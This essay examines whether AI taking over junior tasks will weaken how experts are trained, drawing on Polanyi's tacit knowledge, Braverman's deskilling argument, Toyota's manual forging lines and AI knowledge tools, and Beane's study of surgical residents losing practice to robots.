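# Will AI remove the apprenticeship route to senior roles? Automation, tacit expertise and the training of experts

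## How junior work produces senior experts, and why AI might stop it

New lawyers at large firms usually start by reading contracts. When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers check the target's agreements with suppliers, landlords and lenders, sometimes hundreds of them, for terms that could cause trouble after the sale. Firms give much of this work, known as due diligence, to their newest lawyers. Rosenthal (2025), in *AI Is Changing Law*, remembers it as a slog, but one that taught junior lawyers to spot nuance, recognise patterns and develop a kind of judgment law schools cannot easily teach. With enough of this experience, a lawyer can skim a contract and stop at the clause most likely to end in a dispute, sometimes before she has worked out why.

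Many skilled occupations train their senior people in roughly the same way. New doctors take patient histories, new programmers write simple code, new analysts build valuation models, and someone more experienced checks the result. The apprenticeship route is this path to a senior role through junior work done alongside more experienced people, whether or not anyone calls it an apprenticeship. AI can now do much of this junior work, and economists and practitioners have begun to ask where future experts will come from.

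### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The usual explanation of why a manual could not replace those years of reading goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi (1966), in *The tacit dimension*, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a face they know among a million others, but usually cannot say how. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words, and they learn it mainly through practice and contact with experts. Codified knowledge is written down, so others can learn it from text or instruction. A law student can read that some contracts let a supplier end the agreement when the customer changes owner, which is codified knowledge. A lawyer's sense that a particular supplier, whose contract is oddly worded, will actually do so is mostly tacit.

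An earlier paper, Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), argued that a skilled person attends to the whole of a task while relying on its parts. A cyclist balances through a pattern of small muscle movements that she could not list, and she would ride worse if she gave them her full attention. Polanyi thought diagnosis worked the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he called this knowledge useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside, by practising under a teacher. The teacher's instructions always leave something out, and the student discovers through her own effort what the teacher was unable to tell her.

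Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be made partly explicit. Studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, which can help in training, though he thought such studies were always incomplete. The boundary between tacit and codified knowledge can therefore shift, and people disagree about how far AI will shift it.

### Two products of one job

A junior lawyer who reviews a contract also gets slightly better at reviewing contracts. Economists call this learning by doing. Zhang (2026), in *The Broken Job Ladder*, describes the finished work and the gain in skill as "bundled". Universities teach codified knowledge, such as legal doctrine and accounting standards, and firms then develop judgment through thousands of supervised decisions. His example of judgment is a senior partner who walks away from a merger despite clean financial statements, because the behavior of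 the other company's managers suggests that they are hiding a risk. In Zhang's account, firms never had to decide to produce such experts. They needed routine work done, only juniors could do it, and the work trained them at no extra cost.

This is also why the training doesn't appear in a firm's accounts. The client's bill lists hours and the payroll lists a salary, but neither records what the associate learned that month. Nor can the firm list her judgment as an asset, as it would a building, because she can leave and take it with her. At large law firms, the work juniors produce has been valuable enough without counting the training. Thomson Reuters, reporting on the Legalweek conference, describes a pyramid whose base of junior lawyers earns revenue from document review and first-pass research while, in theory, learning the trade. A manager who uses the accounts to compare a junior with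 an AI system sees only the price of reviewing documents. The AI system can easily be cheaper, and the accounts won't show that no junior was trained.

Patrick Harker (2026), a Wharton School professor who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, goes further in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*. He argues that employers never hired juniors for their output. Partners checked first-year associates' documents and often had them redone, and attending physicians often had to retake the histories that residents took at two in the morning. In his account, employers hired juniors to turn them into seniors, and the work juniors produced along the way helped cover the cost. When AI does that work, juniors no longer help cover the cost, so firms invest less in hiring them and fewer people go on to become seniors.

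Harker sees junior work as a by-product of training, whereas Zhang sees training as a by-product of the work. If Harker is right and firms hire juniors to develop future partners, they still have a reason to hire them after routine work becomes cheap, though each junior now costs them more. If Zhang is right, training may stop without anyone in the firm noticing. Law firms' billing practices fit Zhang's account better, because clients paid for work that Harker calls unproductive, but Harker's hospital example is harder to reconcile with it. The mix probably differs between occupations. Both Harker and Zhang agree that juniors' output used to pay for at least part of their training.

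### Four claims in a chain

"AI will cut off the supply of experts" sounds like a single prediction, but it depends on four claims:

1. AI takes over entry-level tasks, the work that employers usually give to people with little experience.
2. Fewer people then practise those tasks, or the people who remain practise them less.
3. Nothing else replaces the lost practice.
4. Senior roles still need people who had it.

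All four claims have to hold to some degree before a shortage follows, but short statements of the worry often don't separate them. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from MIT research scientist Andrew McAfee, who asked how people were going to learn a job except through on-the-job learning and apprenticeship. The question is fair, but it assumes the third claim without supporting it.

Evidence on whether AI is taking over junior tasks is the easiest to get. According to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), major law firms use AI for research, document review and preparing for litigation. Paul, Weiss, one of these firms, began testing tools such as Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, in 2023 and has since built them into everyday drafting and document analysis. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists password resets, basic contract review and boilerplate code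 among the apprenticeship-level tasks that could be automated, and argues that these tasks together teach judgment, though each is worth little alone. The best test would be a record of which tasks workers hand over to AI. Estimates of AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is used for, are weaker evidence where they measure only what AI could do. Purchases of AI tools are also weaker evidence, because a firm can buy a tool and still have an associate read every page.

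Researchers can look for the loss of practice in hiring and payroll records, which show that junior employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. The cause is disputed, and Harker himself thinks rising interest rates may account for much of the fall. He does think the data clearly show that firms are hiring fewer juniors and not firing the ones they have. But head counts reveal little about what work juniors do. Measuring that would require logs of how many contracts each associate read or how many operations each resident performed, and few employers outside medicine have reason to keep them.

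*Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) describes two outcomes that a simple count of jobs could miss. Firms may keep junior posts but assign them work that more experienced staff used to do, such as independent problem solving and evaluation. Or seniors may supervise AI doing the work that juniors once did under them. In the first case, employers want applicants to already have the judgment they would once have gained in those posts.

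People disagree most about whether something else could replace the lost practice. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* outlines a new career ladder for outsourcing companies that handle customer calls. A worker would start as a voice agent, then move up through handling difficult cases, evaluating quality and designing AI conversations to supervising operations. Each step would still build judgment, but the worker would practise on the AI's output rather than on raw calls. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such ladders or simply hire fewer people and hope to find senior staff elsewhere.

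How well the old practice worked is also in doubt. A writer for the legal news site Above the Law, drawing on the psychologist Ericsson's studies of expertise, argues that repetition alone does not make an expert. The writer says nobody learns to negotiate by reading a pile of contracts, and that a few pivotal documents picked out by AI may teach more than endless emails of little legal significance. If so, the professions could drop much of the drudgery with little harm to training. Rosenthal's memory of her early years cannot settle this, because although she did the dull work and became a good judge of contracts, she could not tell which hours had taught her.

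Researchers can test how AI affects learning by training one group with it and another without it, then comparing how both perform unaided. History also offers evidence, because machines took over trainees' work in several industries long before language models, and we can check whether those industries found another way to train people. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that earlier waves of automation, such as cash machines and office software, often removed particular tasks but left broad routes into the surrounding occupation, whereas AI may narrow those routes. The contrast is plausible but needs checking case by case.

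The claim that senior roles will still need people with this practice is a prediction, and the most direct challenge to it comes from a model. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) assumes that AI vendors gradually codify tacit knowledge by learning from the practice of many firms. In the model, a junior in 2022 could handle the half of tasks that were codified. By 2035, a junior with AI can handle 57 percent of tasks, or 70 percent in a firm that also captures its own seniors' know-how. The junior can do the extra tasks without having the skill because the tool supplies it. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not observations. They do show that the last step of the argument, that senior roles will still need this practice, would fail only if the tacit part of senior work kept shrinking, and fast enough to matter before today's seniors retire.

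In the same model, the firm can set aside a fifth of the work that AI does not cover and have juniors do it unaided as practice. Their skill in 2035 is then 0.48 on the model's scale instead of 0.39, but quality falls short on 4 percent of the firm's work every year.

A better way to test the last claim would be to give the same AI-produced work, with known errors, to people who came up through junior practice and people who did not, and see which group finds more of the errors. Even then, much of the answer will take years to emerge, because a lawyer who starts in 2026 will not be a senior partner until well into the 2030s. For now, the evidence has to come from older technologies, short experiments and models.

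### Three different harms

Suppose a law firm that used to hire twenty associates a year now hires ten. That is a loss of junior posts. Suppose instead that it still hires twenty, but AI does the first reading and the associates mostly approve what it found. The associates learn less, so the harm is to skill formation, the gaining of a new skill. Or suppose a partner who once read contracts closely has left that work to AI for five years and no longer reads them as well. This is skill decay, the weakening of a skill through lack of use, and it can happen in a firm that has not changed its hiring.

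*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing three terms together for the ways AI can harm clinicians' skills. Deskilling is the erosion of an ability a clinician already has, never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI displaces the thinking that would have formed it, and mis-skilling is learning faulty habits from AI's mistakes. *AI In Dental Education* uses the same terms, applying never-skilling to trainees and deskilling to experienced clinicians. But seniority is only a rough guide to which risk applies, because an experienced doctor is close to a beginner with a condition she has hardly ever seen.

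Evidence for one of these harms is not evidence for the others. A study in which experienced doctors get worse after using AI does not directly show how students learn, and a fall in hiring does not show that the juniors who did get jobs are learning less. Losses of posts and losses of learning compound, because the number of new experts is roughly the number of juniors who enter multiplied by the share who become competent. If a profession cut its intake by 30 percent and that share also fell by 20 percent, it would produce 44 percent fewer new experts. Skill decay affects existing experts, but it can also harm the next generation because those experts teach them.

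### Braverman and the older argument about deskilling

Harry Braverman, who began an apprenticeship as a coppersmith in a Brooklyn naval shipyard in 1937 and later became a publisher, shaped the wider debate about machines and skill. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) argues that employers under capitalism break complex work into simple operations so that they can hire cheaper workers for most of them and keep control of the whole. In Braverman's account, planning moves to managers and engineers, and everyone else carries out instructions. He drew on Charles Babbage, who observed in 1832 that an owner who divides a process need buy only the exact amount of skill that each step requires.

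Braverman did not coin the word "de-skilling", though the encyclopedia entry *de-skilling* treats it as a summary of this thesis. *Upskill Your Career* (O'Toole, 2017), a message to a mailing list on American English, traces "de-skill" to a report of February 1938. The head of Britain's air staff had told a dinner of aircraft inspectors that industry could de-skill aircraft manufacturing jobs but not inspection. He meant reducing the skill that a job requires. Braverman meant that too, but he also thought that workers themselves became less skilled, because they lost their crafts without gaining enough in return. The medical writers use the word only for a person's loss of skill.

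The main reply is that automation also creates skilled work. Braverman addressed this argument in his last chapter. Harry Jerome had concluded in the 1930s that further mechanisation would probably raise the average skill that work required, and later writers pointed to longer schooling and the movement of workers out of labouring jobs. Braverman answered that the average can rise while most workers lose skill, if engineers gain a great deal. He also argued that much of the apparent rise in skill came from how jobs were labelled. A US census official had created a class of machine operatives, whom people then called semi-skilled, so a truck driver ranked above a man who could harness and manage a team of horses. Critics have since complained that Braverman overemphasised deskilling and neglected "reskilling", as John Bellamy Foster, who defends him, notes in the introduction to the 1998 edition.

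Braverman was right to be suspicious of the labels, but the new skilled jobs may still have been real, and by his own account engineers and managers gained control over the work. The worry about AI is how anyone will become an engineer, a partner or a surgeon when machines do the work on which beginners used to learn. New skilled jobs resolve that worry only if beginners can get into them.

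## Toyota's manual production lines

Toyota faced this problem in its factories years before AI chatbots were widely used. By the early 2010s, machines did almost all the forging at the Honsha plant in Toyota City, the carmaker's oldest, and the younger workers there had only known automation. Toyota then brought back some manual work that production no longer required, so that they could learn it.

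### By hand first, then by machine

According to Toyota, its production system has two pillars. Just-in-time means making only what the next step needs, when it needs it and in the right amount. Jidoka, which the company loosely translates as "automation with a human touch", means a machine stops itself when it detects a fault, and a worker who notices one can pull a cord to stop the line. A lit board then shows that something is wrong, so nobody has to watch a machine that is running well. Toyota traces jidoka to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, who in 1896 developed a loom that stopped when the weft thread broke.

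Toyota also has a rule for building such machines. Workers must first be able to do the job smoothly and correctly by hand. They must then use kaizen, the continuous improvement of work in small steps, to remove waste, inconsistency and unreasonable demands on the worker until anyone can do the job. After that, they work out how to detect when the job is going wrong, and build both the work and the check into a machine.

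Suppose a part is designed with six bolts. People who fit it by hand for a few weeks may find that one bolt is hard to reach and does nothing useful. An engineer who automated the job on the first day would have bought a robot with an arm long enough to reach that bolt.

The rule makes the job require less skill, which is the deskilling Braverman complained of. But Toyota wants the workers to become more skilled, because it expects them to keep improving the line. The company argues that machines and software cannot evolve on their own and that "only humans can implement kaizen". Takahiro Fujimoto, who studies manufacturing at the University of Tokyo, was more cautious in a Bloomberg report that the NZ Herald carried in April 2014. He saw no harm in mechanisation itself, but thought that a company that sticks to one particular way of mechanising may stop improving.

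### Kawai and the "gods"

*Automotive manufacturing requires human innovation* (Bork, 2018) recounts that Mitsuru Kawai started in Toyota's forging shop at 15 and shaped hot metal with pliers and a hammer. He started in 1963, when the most experienced workers were known as "gods". Kawai told Bloomberg, in a 2014 report also carried by The Japan Times, that they "could make anything". He later built a robot line to do the work he had once done by hand, so he knew what the machines were doing, but the people who came after him often didn't.

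Around 2003 he began to worry that this knowledge was disappearing. Toyota UK's *TNGA explained* (2015) gives another reason for his concern. People at Toyota's plants in developing countries still worked by hand, and engineers from Japan who had lost those skills could only offer advice, "like a pundit".

Akio Toyoda, then Toyota's president, had reached a similar view from his own training. Early in his career he worked in an internal consulting division that Taiichi Ohno, the main architect of Toyota's production system, had set up in 1970. Jeffrey Liker, a University of Michigan engineering professor who has written several books on Toyota, told Bloomberg that a newcomer there got three months to solve a problem, such as one at a supplier's loading dock. His boss could have solved it in three weeks and the boss's boss in about three days, but neither would tell him the answer. Toyoda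 thought that Toyota had stopped giving people this time to struggle with problems while it was growing fast in the 2000s. In 2009 the company began recalling more than 10 million vehicles over unintended acceleration.

Toyoda asked Kawai to restore manual skill across the Japanese plants, and by 2014 the plants had about 100 workspaces for it. In 2017, Kawai became the first graduate of Toyota's vocational school to be made a vice president. The Japan Times (2018) reported that at 70 he still went to the forging plant every day to teach.

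### What trainees do at Honsha

Liker visited Kawai in July 2013 and described the training in *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes*, written for the construction company Gray. At a weekly "my machine" meeting, trainees stood on the factory floor with pencil and paper and drew what was happening inside an automated machine, looking for points where defects could arise. Operators who have only pressed the start button have to learn how the machine works before they can draw this.

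Workers then began making engine crankshafts by hand in one corner of the forging shop, twisting, turning and hammering the hot metal. *Nurturing People to Take on Challenges* (2024), from Toyota's own news site, Toyota Times, gives the steel's temperature as around 1,250ºC. If the steel is too hot it may melt, and if it is too cool the press cannot shape it properly. Hiroshi Tonozono, a project manager in the forging division, says a skilled worker can judge temperature by sight, pressure by sound, wear by touch and deterioration by smell. This is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and Tonozono says it makes forging difficult to digitize.

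Once trainees could do the job, they found and removed waste in it. They then used what they had learned to reprogram or rebuild the machines on the automated lines.

Some of the training equipment also showed trainees how simple a production line could be. Kawai had an old line shipped from Toyota's plant in São Bernardo, Brazil, where low volumes had forced workers to manage with simple machines. Toyota's newer factories used lights to show operators which part to pick, and an alarm to warn them if they picked the wrong one. At Honsha the team replaced this with a metal card cut like a key, which opened only the bin that held the right part. Accounts of this line differ. Liker describes forging and assembly cells some 75 years old, which would put them in Brazil about a year after Toyota was founded. Toyota UK dates the line to 1970 and says it made part of a van's transmission.

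The clearest example of the whole cycle is the welding of the Land Cruiser's base. Kawai told Bork that he noticed the robots' seams were too wide and had some defects, so he shut down the robot line and had people weld by hand. The welders could see that the gap was a millimetre wide in one place and half that in another, and adjusting to it cut the use of welding wire by 10 percent. The same workers then programmed the robots, which went back into service. Three people had been re-welding faulty seams, but now one was enough to check quality, and Toyota retrained the other two for other work.

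The welders' skill improved the robots, and the better robots left less welding for people to do. A firm that repeats this cycle eventually runs out of work for people to practice on, unless it sets some aside.

### The claimed results

Bloomberg reported in April 2014 that what workers learned by hand had helped Toyota shorten its crankshaft production line by 96 percent in three years. Toyota had also cut material waste in crankshaft production at Honsha by about 10 percent. Liker replied to the Bloomberg story in *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota*, also written for Gray, and measured floor space instead. He reported that the training line from Brazil took up 50 percent less space after three years of improvement, and that the automated lines had made major gains in productivity, space and quality. In his earlier article, he reported that annual defects fell from 2,004 to almost zero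 within a year of the first drawing sessions, and that manual trials had halved the complexity of some lines.

A 96 percent reduction would shorten a 100-metre line to 4 metres, which suggests that Toyota changed the process rather than trimmed it. But the figures come from Toyota, through visitors whom Kawai showed around, and at least one number in these accounts cannot be literally true. Liker wrote that for 50 years Kawai had had the task of raising productivity by 2 percent every month. That makes sense only as a target, because achieving it would have meant each worker producing more than 140,000 times as much as at the start.

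It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from manual training. After losing money in the 2008 recession, Toyota set out to cut fixed costs everywhere. Kawai's team was trying to make lines shorter and simpler anyway. Toyoda had also halted construction of new plants for three years, partly, Liker believes, to force people to get more out of the space they had. In the drawing sessions, people looked for defects every week, which might have reduced defects even if nobody had learned to forge. Separating these causes would require comparing Honsha with a similar plant that had the same cost targets but no manual line, and none of these accounts does that.

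The Land Cruiser case is stronger evidence, though it is one anecdote from the man who ran the program. The welders saw something specific that the robots could not detect, and the robots did better once they were taught it.

### Toyota did not replace its robots with people

Toyota still used robots widely, although Bloomberg ran a headline about humans stealing jobs from robots and Bork wrote that Kawai was "throwing out the robots" as often as he could. The same Bloomberg article reported that 760 robots took part in 96 percent of the production process at Toyota's Motomachi plant, and that Kawai did not foresee a day without them. Bork also described watching a robot pull a glowing rod from a furnace and press it into a crankshaft, a few metres from two people who were checking and polishing parts. Liker wrote in reply to Bloomberg that manual work was still a small portion of forging,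 machining, welding and painting, and that machines did all the stamping and injection moulding.

Bork also reports that robots did less than 10 percent of the work on Toyota's assembly lines. This is consistent with the Motomachi figure, because a robot can take part in a process in which people do most of the work. People still did most of the fitting of seats, cables and trim, as they had for years before Kawai's program.

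Toyota cut back automation in some places, mainly for reasons other than training. Liker says the company had automated its engine, transmission and assembly plants too far and too fast, and had found the machines expensive to buy and maintain. It then designed a new engine assembly line with far less automation. Readers could easily confuse this change with the manual forging, but the manual lines were specifically for training, and Toyota accepted that they were less efficient. According to Toyota UK, Kawai said the line from Brazil was 50 percent less efficient than a fully automated one, but considered it vital for training engineers.

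### Teaching a robot calligraphy

Kawai explained the purpose of the skill in a February 2018 presentation, *Monozukuri Supporting Toyota's Competitiveness* (monozukuri is Japanese for the art of making things). One slide compared two examples of a robot writing a character with a brush. In one, the robot had been taught by someone who had studied calligraphy, and in the other by someone who had not. Kawai used the comparison to argue that a robot writes beautifully only if a skilled person teaches it.

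Kawai's factory example was spray painting, where Toyota built a craftsman's movements into a robot. The robot then turned less at the ends of each pass and painted the ends together with the main surface instead of separately. He called the process a snowball, in which human skill improves the machine and people then build further skill on that.

The demonstration supports the claim that somebody has to have the skill, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people need it. If one calligrapher can teach one robot, and Toyota can copy the program to a thousand more, the company could manage with very few calligraphers. Kawai would answer that production keeps changing, so a company needs people who can work out the next method as well as record the last one. That is plausible for a carmaker moving from engines to batteries, but it doesn't require every worker to be a master.

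### What Toyota does now

As of November 2024, Toyota's forging division at Honsha still deliberately kept processes in which people see, touch and work the steel themselves. In 2023, Toyota described a workshop where master craftsmen (takumi) and junior artisans make things together from sheet metal without blueprints, so that the juniors learn the skill.

Toyota has also started to store expertise in software. Microsoft's *Toyota is deploying AI agents to harness the collective wisdom of engineers* describes a system called O-Beya, or "big room", after Toyota's name for a team that works together in one space. The system had nine AI agents when Microsoft wrote about it, each covering a subject such as vibration, fuel consumption or regulation. An engineer can question one or more of them and get a single combined answer. The agents draw on past design reports, current regulations and veteran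 engineers' handwritten documents. About 800 powertrain engineers, who work on the engine and the parts that carry its power to the wheels, have had access since January 2024.

Kenji Onishi, who leads the project, said it was meant to keep knowledge from being lost when senior experts retire. But most of what O-Beya holds is codified knowledge, which someone had already written down. The engineer whom Microsoft interviewed had used it to look up equipment specifications for measuring exhaust emissions. It saved him a long search, but he could have found the answer in a document. Onishi said people used the system hundreds of times a month, which is at most about once for each engineer with access. Human experts review its answers so that Toyota can improve them, and that will be harder once those experts have left. Microsoft supplies the technology, so it had good reason to present it well.

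Toyota has since widened the effort. Woven by Toyota's *Five Toyota Group Companies to Accelerate Skill Development and Innovation in AI* (2025) announced an investment program, the Global AI Accelerator, whose 11 initial areas include "Knowledge Retention and Transfer". In an interview with CDO Magazine, a Toyota executive said that AI assistants give new employees "the knowledge of a 20-year veteran". The executive described a process engineer who had once spent seven hours on a machine calibration fault, working from huge, unsearchable manuals, and said the assistant now solved it in 15 seconds.

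This is hard to reconcile with the approach of the division where Akio Toyoda's bosses withheld the answer for three months. Seven hours in a bad manual may have taught the engineer nothing useful, or it may be how he came to understand the machine. Toyota would have to test engineers without the assistant to find out.

*400.000 neue Roboter* (Ciupek, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported in September that Toyota plans to put 150,000 robots of its own design into its plants and 250,000 into those of group companies and large suppliers. About 500,000 industrial robots now work in all of Japan. *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028* (Youd, 2026) says Toyota's new robots will work alongside people. In November the company set up a robotics division that will draw on data from its factories, according to *Toyota launches robotics unit, leveraging factory data* (Chiang,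 2026).

One of the new robots, ELEY, learns by imitation. *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人，助力生产自动化*, 李's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays the details from Nikkei Asia. A worker wears a tool shaped like the robot's two fingers and repeats a task while the robot watches. ELEY learned to fold T-shirts almost perfectly in two weeks and about 1,500 attempts. Toyota intends to share training data between its factories, so that robots in one country can use what robots in another have learned. Toyota has about 18,000 takumi for the robots to learn from, and the robots may later teach new employees.

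This matters for the argument about tacit knowledge because a robot can copy a skill that a worker has not put into words. In Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers*, Gill Pratt, Toyota's chief scientist, says that nobody hand-codes how the company's other learning robots use their sensors, and that these robots can combine parts of a skill to handle situations their training did not include. If such robots learn to forge as well as fold, some of the skill that Kawai's trainees acquire at the furnace could pass directly to a machine.

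In Toyota's *Changing the Future Through Gentle Touch*, the researcher Toshihide Yamada admits that the robot ELEY trails the world's best technology in reliability over long hours, in reaching the same position precisely each time, and in the data systems behind its learning. His team plans to improve it quickly by turning its successes and failures into training data. That would weaken Toyota's old claim that machines cannot improve on their own, at least in how they carry out a task. Toyota still expects people to make the improvements that come from deciding a task is unnecessary, as with the sixth bolt.

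### Would it work in an office?

A law firm could copy the method, for example by having new associates read all the contracts in one acquisition without AI, compare their findings with the AI's, and use the differences to change how the firm uses the tool. This would work as Kawai says it does at Honsha only if reviewing contracts is like making crankshafts in several ways.

Mistakes on a manual production line show up soon. A welder sees a bad seam within minutes, whereas an associate at a law firm who misjudges a termination clause may not find out for years, if ever. The firm could train associates on old deals whose outcomes it already knows, though someone would have to prepare them.

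The people who practise must also be able to change the machine. Toyota's welders programmed their own robots, and Hans-Jürgen Classen, an expert on Japanese management whom Bork interviewed, thought Toyota differed from other large carmakers because it relied on its own know-how rather than outside engineers. A law firm usually buys its AI from a vendor, so its associates can rewrite instructions and decide which documents a person should read, but they cannot retrain the model. By practising, they would still learn to read contracts, but less of what they learned would improve the automated work. Toyota justified the cost of its manual lines by that improvement.

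Keeping some work manual could raise costs by a much larger proportion in a law firm than in a factory. If a manual line is 50 percent less efficient, it needs twice the labor, so a factory that makes a twentieth of its output that way needs only about 5 percent more labor in total. Suppose AI reviews a contract for a hundredth of what an associate costs. A firm that gives a twentieth of its contracts to associates would spend nearly six times as much on review as one that uses AI for everything. That is still only about 6 percent of what it spent when associates read every contract, so the firm could afford it, but a rival that used only AI could charge less.

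Toyota could also expect to keep the people it trained. Kawai had been there for 52 years by 2015, and Onishi had stayed for 18 after joining straight from university. Kawai's presentation listed "long term stability" between labor and management among the company's principles. By contrast, many young lawyers and programmers change employers within a few years, and firms hesitate to pay for training in general skills, which are worth as much to other employers, when a competitor may benefit.

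Timing matters as well. When Toyota decided to restore manual forging, Kawai could still teach it and a plant in Brazil still had the simple machines. An office that waits until its last unaided readers of contracts have retired would have to rediscover the skill, if it still needed it. (Kawai trained people to improve machines, and whether people who merely supervise AI need hands-on skill is a separate question.)

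Toyota has described a different approach in its offices. Jason Ballard, a vice president at Toyota Motor North America, said that experienced employees had kept the supply chain running through the pandemic and the chip shortage, and that this showed how far the company depended on individual judgment. "We can't continue to count on that," he said. Mills (2026) reports his comments in *Seeking Value*, part of a series presented by the consulting firm Cognizant. Toyota began to reduce this dependence by using machine learning to forecast demand.

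## Surgery and finance: trainees who lost their practice to machines

Toyota reserved manual work for its trainees to practise on, but teaching hospitals did not do the same when surgical robots arrived. Surgical trainees kept their posts but lost most of their operating time. Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years watching how this happened. His study, *Shadow Learning* (2018), appeared in print in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 2019.

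Beane studied the da Vinci system, made by Intuitive, in which a surgeon sits at a console and steers four arms that hold the instruments. So the practice that trainees lost went to senior surgeons rather than to the robot, because a senior surgeon could now do alone what used to take two people.

### Four hands or two

Beane compared open and robotic surgery at five US hospitals. He then interviewed people at 13 more top-tier teaching hospitals, including trainees whose senior surgeons rated them high-performing or average. In his article for IEEE Spectrum, reposted on SurgRob as *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he reports observing 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total. An earlier article gives a figure of close to a thousand hours of robotic and open surgery, so the smaller figure may cover only part of the fieldwork.

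Open surgery usually needs four hands, so a resident, a doctor training as a specialist, stands beside or across from the attending surgeon, who is responsible for the patient. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* describes their arms as often entangled. The resident can see where the surgeon puts each finger and how pulling harder on the tissue changes the view. Much of what she learns this way is tacit knowledge, and she gets the chance to learn it because the surgeon needs her there.

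*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) follows a senior resident, whom Beane calls Kristen, through two prostate operations. She leads the first, an open operation, with the attending's hands next to hers, and lets a junior resident sew the last line of stitches. Six months later she assists with a robotic operation. The attending sits at a console 15 feet from the patient and does nearly everything himself while Kristen watches. She will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of the four-hour procedure.

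Beane reported in Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015) that residents at the sites he studied generally spent ten to twenty times less time operating in robotic surgery than in open surgery. For the rest of a robotic operation, they held a tool that cleared smoke and fluid, or watched on a screen. A chief of urology told him that "watching movies does not make you an actor".

The practice trainees did get was also worse, according to *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (Masuda, 2020). Surgeons "helicopter taught", giving constant feedback that the whole room could hear and repeatedly taking back control. One trainee, Kristen, had an attending who could take control by tapping a touch screen.

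The attending had good reasons to keep the controls. Beane watched an expert remove possibly cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes, and on another day watched a resident struggle with the same task for forty. Residents are slow in open surgery too, but there the surgeon cannot easily manage without one. Zhang describes work and training as "bundled", which fits open surgery well, but the robot separated them. The hospital still employed the resident and could count her as present, so staffing records would have shown no change.

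### How a minority learned anyway

Some residents did become skilled with the robot. Beane found that they relied on three practices that broke with the norms of medical training. He called these "shadow learning" because residents did them out of view. Hospitals neither forbade nor punished the practices.

Some residents engaged in what he called premature specialisation. They began seeking experience with robots in medical school or earlier, through research projects or mentors who could get them access, and neglected other subjects or their personal lives to do it.

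Some residents also used abstract rehearsal, meaning practice away from patients. One resident told Beane that he had watched a one-hour video of a procedure perhaps 200 times. Others used the da Vinci's simulator, but the software often ran only on the real console, so they had to wait until an operating room was empty, usually in the evening. A resident who had become fluent this way might impress a surgeon and get more time on the console. But public videos tended to show operations in which nothing went wrong, and some surgeons said that simulators included too few of the ways one mistake leads to another. Residents who recorded and annotated operations themselves learned more from video, because they had to classify each phase, technique and response to a surprise.

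The third practice, undersupervised struggle, meant operating near the limit of one's ability with little expert help, often against hospital policy. Some residents worked for star surgeons who were in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Urology residents also rotated into departments where the attendings knew less about robots. Those attendings let them operate because they trusted residents from an elite program and were less able to recognize poor work. The residents told Beane they were often tense and nervous, but he thought they learned because of the struggle.

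Each practice had drawbacks. If a surgeon nicks a vein during a robotic operation, the team may have to detach the robot quickly and open the patient up. Beane's data suggested that residents who had specialised early would not be ready for that. Beane (2018) also wrote that many of the residents who did well gained console time that their peers lost, and ended up too specialised for the general jobs they were going into. A surgeon who hands over the controls for only a few minutes per operation will tend to choose the resident who already looks competent, which widens the gap between residents.

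When residents struggled without enough supervision, patients bore the risk. Beane says shadow learning can cause harm, but he did not compare complication rates between supervised and unsupervised residents, so the size of that risk is unknown. It is also unclear how much of the residents' skill came from these practices. High-performing residents used them extensively, but residents willing to watch a video 200 times probably differ from their peers in other ways too.

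### From 18 hospitals to a whole profession

Beane watched operations in person, so he could see how trainees lost their practice. The surgeon no longer needed a second pair of hands, was accountable for the result, and could take over with one tap. This would have been hard to discover through a survey. But fieldwork at a small number of hospitals provides little evidence of how common the problem is.

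According to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, Beane told Wired that at most one in five residents at top-tier institutions were succeeding at robotic surgery. This figure is an informed guess. He had studied mostly urology, the specialty with the most experience of the da Vinci robot, to see best practice, which could have made training look better or worse than average. He found that surgeons at mid-tier hospitals were under less pressure to work fast, so they were more willing to let trainees operate.

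His broader claims have less evidence behind them. In TD Magazine he wrote that "in millions of workplaces" technology separates novices from experts and keeps people from learning new skills. His 2020 article draws on colleagues' field studies outside surgery, but several of these describe problems other than lost practice, such as poor training. In Los Angeles, police chiefs expected officers to work out for themselves how to use computer forecasts of crime, and many never did.

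Surveys since then suggest that trainees in many places still get limited practice. *Need for formalized robotic training and curriculum in obstetrics and gynecology residency* surveyed 75 US residents and found that 93 percent could sit at the console during surgery, but 60 percent had never done half of an operation. Some of the residents were in their first years of training, when few would expect to do that much. In urology, respondents to the international survey *Current training landscape for novice robotic surgeons* most often said that 20 to 30 percent of their hospital's robotic cancer operations, and 10 to 20 percent of its other robotic operations, were open to novices.

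Experience also varies a lot between trainees. *Balancing the scales* followed 39 general surgery residents through a robotics course. They had taken part in an average of 10.4 robotic operations beforehand, with a standard deviation of 11.6, so a few must have done far more than the rest. This fits Beane's account of a minority who get most of the practice, though the residents' experience may differ only because they rotated through different departments.

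Trainees' self-reports may exaggerate how much practice they have lost. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) compared residents' estimates of their share of each operation with the console's records at a community hospital program in Cincinnati. The residents had done more than they thought.

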